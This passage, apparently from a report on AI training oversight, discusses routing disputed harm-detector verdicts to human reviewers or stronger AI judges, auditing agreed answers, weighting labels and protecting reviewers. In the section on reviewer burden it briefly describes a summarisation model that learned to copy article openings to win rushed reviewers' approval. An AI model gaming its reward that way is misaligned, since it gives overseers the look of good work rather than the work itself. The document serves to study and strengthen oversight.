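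In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to give every pair of answers a preference label, and trained a reward model on those labels. They then replaced GPT-4o's labels with human ones on pairs where the reward model gave little support to GPT-4o's choice. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as when choosing pairs at random.

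That comparison overstates the value of choosing the right pairs. The method also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out doubtful GPT-4o labels, and the description of the random baseline mentions neither step. In a smaller test without these two steps, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Before the experiment, the researchers had also reversed 25% of the original human labels because a reward model disagreed with them, so some of the "human" labels were really the model's, which probably made them easier for another reward model to learn.

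They found that spreading the labels over several rounds worked better than collecting them all at once, by up to 4.2 percentage points, but that dividing them into smaller batches brought no clear further benefit. A developer may therefore lose little by collecting verdicts in a few large rounds instead of at every step.

### A stronger model as the first reviewer

A stronger AI model can review disputes first and leave only the hardest for people. If it settled 90% of the disputes, the 200 human reviews per step would fall to 20.

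Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a stronger AI judge inside the training update. A small reward model compares pairs of answers and estimates how unfamiliar each pair is from its distance to the model's training data. The system sends unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and immediately uses its verdict to calculate advantages. It doesn't send pairs that are merely close calls, since a better judge may not be able to settle those.

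On RewardBench, a test of general answer quality, sending 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 87.5%. The results on safety questions were less clear:

| Safety questions in | No pairs sent | Unfamiliar pairs sent | Random pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (43% sent) | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
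| RM-Bench (44% sent) | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Random selection did better on one benchmark and worse on the other. The small reward model was already almost as accurate as DeepSeek-R1 on safety, so choosing the right pairs could help only a little.

The researchers also trained models with this method and tested them on general chat. Using the method to choose 18% of pairs to send gave a win rate of 29.8% on the Arena-Hard test, compared with 28.5% when pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% when none were sent. But sending about 6% at random gave 26.5%, lower than sending none, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

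The strong model may also be wrong on the cases that matter most. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether cited web pages were relevant to a claim and supported it. The models disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions, and a person settled each one. No model reliably matched that person. Depending on the model, agreement ranged from 38% to 85% on disputed decisions about relevance and from 43% to 67% on those about factual support. Before using a stronger model to settle disputes about harm, a developer should compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of disputed answers, because its accuracy on ordinary answers could be misleading.

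### Auditing answers on which the detectors agree

If only disputed answers go to human reviewers, the reviewers never see harmful answers that all the detectors pass. The scores alone can't identify these answers, so part of the review budget should go to a random sample of answers on which the detectors agree.

In the earlier example, about 0.1% of all answers after training were harmful and got past all three detectors. If a developer spent 10% of the 200 reviews per step on random audits, reviewers would read 20,000 answers that the detectors agreed on during the run and find about 20 harmful ones. That is a low yield compared with reviewing disputes, but reviewing disputes would have found none of these answers, because all three detectors passed them.

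Harmful answers are more common on some prompts than others, so developers should audit dangerous prompts more heavily, as long as they choose randomly among the answers to each kind of prompt. On the prompt that the model nearly always answered harmfully, 51% of answers were harmful and unflagged after training. Reviewing ten random answers to that prompt would almost certainly find at least one of these.

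If an audit of 300 random answers finds no harm, the developer can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of such answers are harmful. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews, or 250 hours. The audits should also include answers that every detector flags, because the detectors may all be biased against the same dialect or topic.

The developer needs to weight the labels before using them to recalibrate the detectors. If reviewers read 180 of 200 disputed answers and 20 of 3,800 agreed ones, each disputed label should count about 1.1 times and each agreed label 190 times. Without these weights, the disputed answers would dominate the calibration. With the texts OpenAI chose, for example, an unweighted calibration would treat about 40% of all text as undesired.

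In Leung and colleagues' study, a person also checked the 870 unanimous decisions and confirmed them. This suggests audits might sometimes find little, but the reviewer had seen the models' decisions and may have deferred to them. Kohli's labels came from people who hadn't seen the models' answers, and they did reveal unanimous mistakes. So auditors should judge the answer before they learn what the panel decided.

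Leung and colleagues suggest making the reward less noisy by choosing judges that agree with each other more often. That would also send fewer answers to human reviewers, but if the judges agree because they make the same mistakes, those mistakes would affect the reward without a reviewer seeing them.

### Conflicting verdicts and unclear rules

Asking several reviewers about each answer improves accuracy but takes more work. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking test, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Asking two people, and a third only if they disagree, reduces the work. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this method takes an average of 2.3 reviews per answer and gives the right result 89.6% of the time.

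That calculation assumes a correct label exists. If reviewers keep disagreeing about similar answers, the developer can record the share who object as a soft label, or check whether the content policy is clear.

Disputes can come from a single badly worded instruction. In Leung and colleagues' study, 263 of the 378 disputes were about relevance. The instructions asked whether a web page was on the same topic as the claim, but also whether it provided supporting information, which was meant to be a separate question. The models often disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. Rewriting one line might have prevented many of these disputes, while settling them one at a time would leave the faulty wording unchanged.

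Bachar and colleagues give their language models separate labels for inconclusive evidence, such as a video transcript with a missing part, and for an unclear rule. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, and cases with an unclear rule prompt the team to revise its guidelines. Removing these labels raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models, though this doesn't prove that the models gave the right reason. Human reviewers could use the same two labels. When a developer changes a rule, people need to relabel the affected answers, or the detectors will keep learning the old rule.

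### The burden on reviewers

Rushed reviewers can damage the reward. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that mostly copied the opening sentences of each article. The team blamed time pressure, because a copied sentence is quick to recognise as accurate. A hurried reviewer of harmful content might similarly approve refusals at a glance and flag anything that mentions a weapon.

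Reading descriptions of abuse, suicide or violence for hours can also distress people, and a good selection method makes this worse because it finds more harmful texts. At five minutes each, a reviewer reads 96 texts in an eight-hour day. At the rates in OpenAI's study, about 38 of them would be undesired if the software chose the texts, and about three if it picked them at random. A developer can limit the hours each person spends on disturbing material, let people decline whole categories, and mix in answers from random audits, most of which will be harmless. Sampling by flag pattern also reduces the number of harmful answers that anyone has to read.

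For some harms, the number of qualified people limits how many answers can be reviewed. Few reviewers can tell whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a nerve agent, and a developer may not want to show such answers to many people. Yet for these harms the earlier cost calculation favours reviewing every answer with a single flag, which would mean more than 1,000 answers per step if all the prompts were of this kind. A developer with three qualified chemists would have to give them a small sample and penalise the other flagged answers without review, even though most of those would be harmless.
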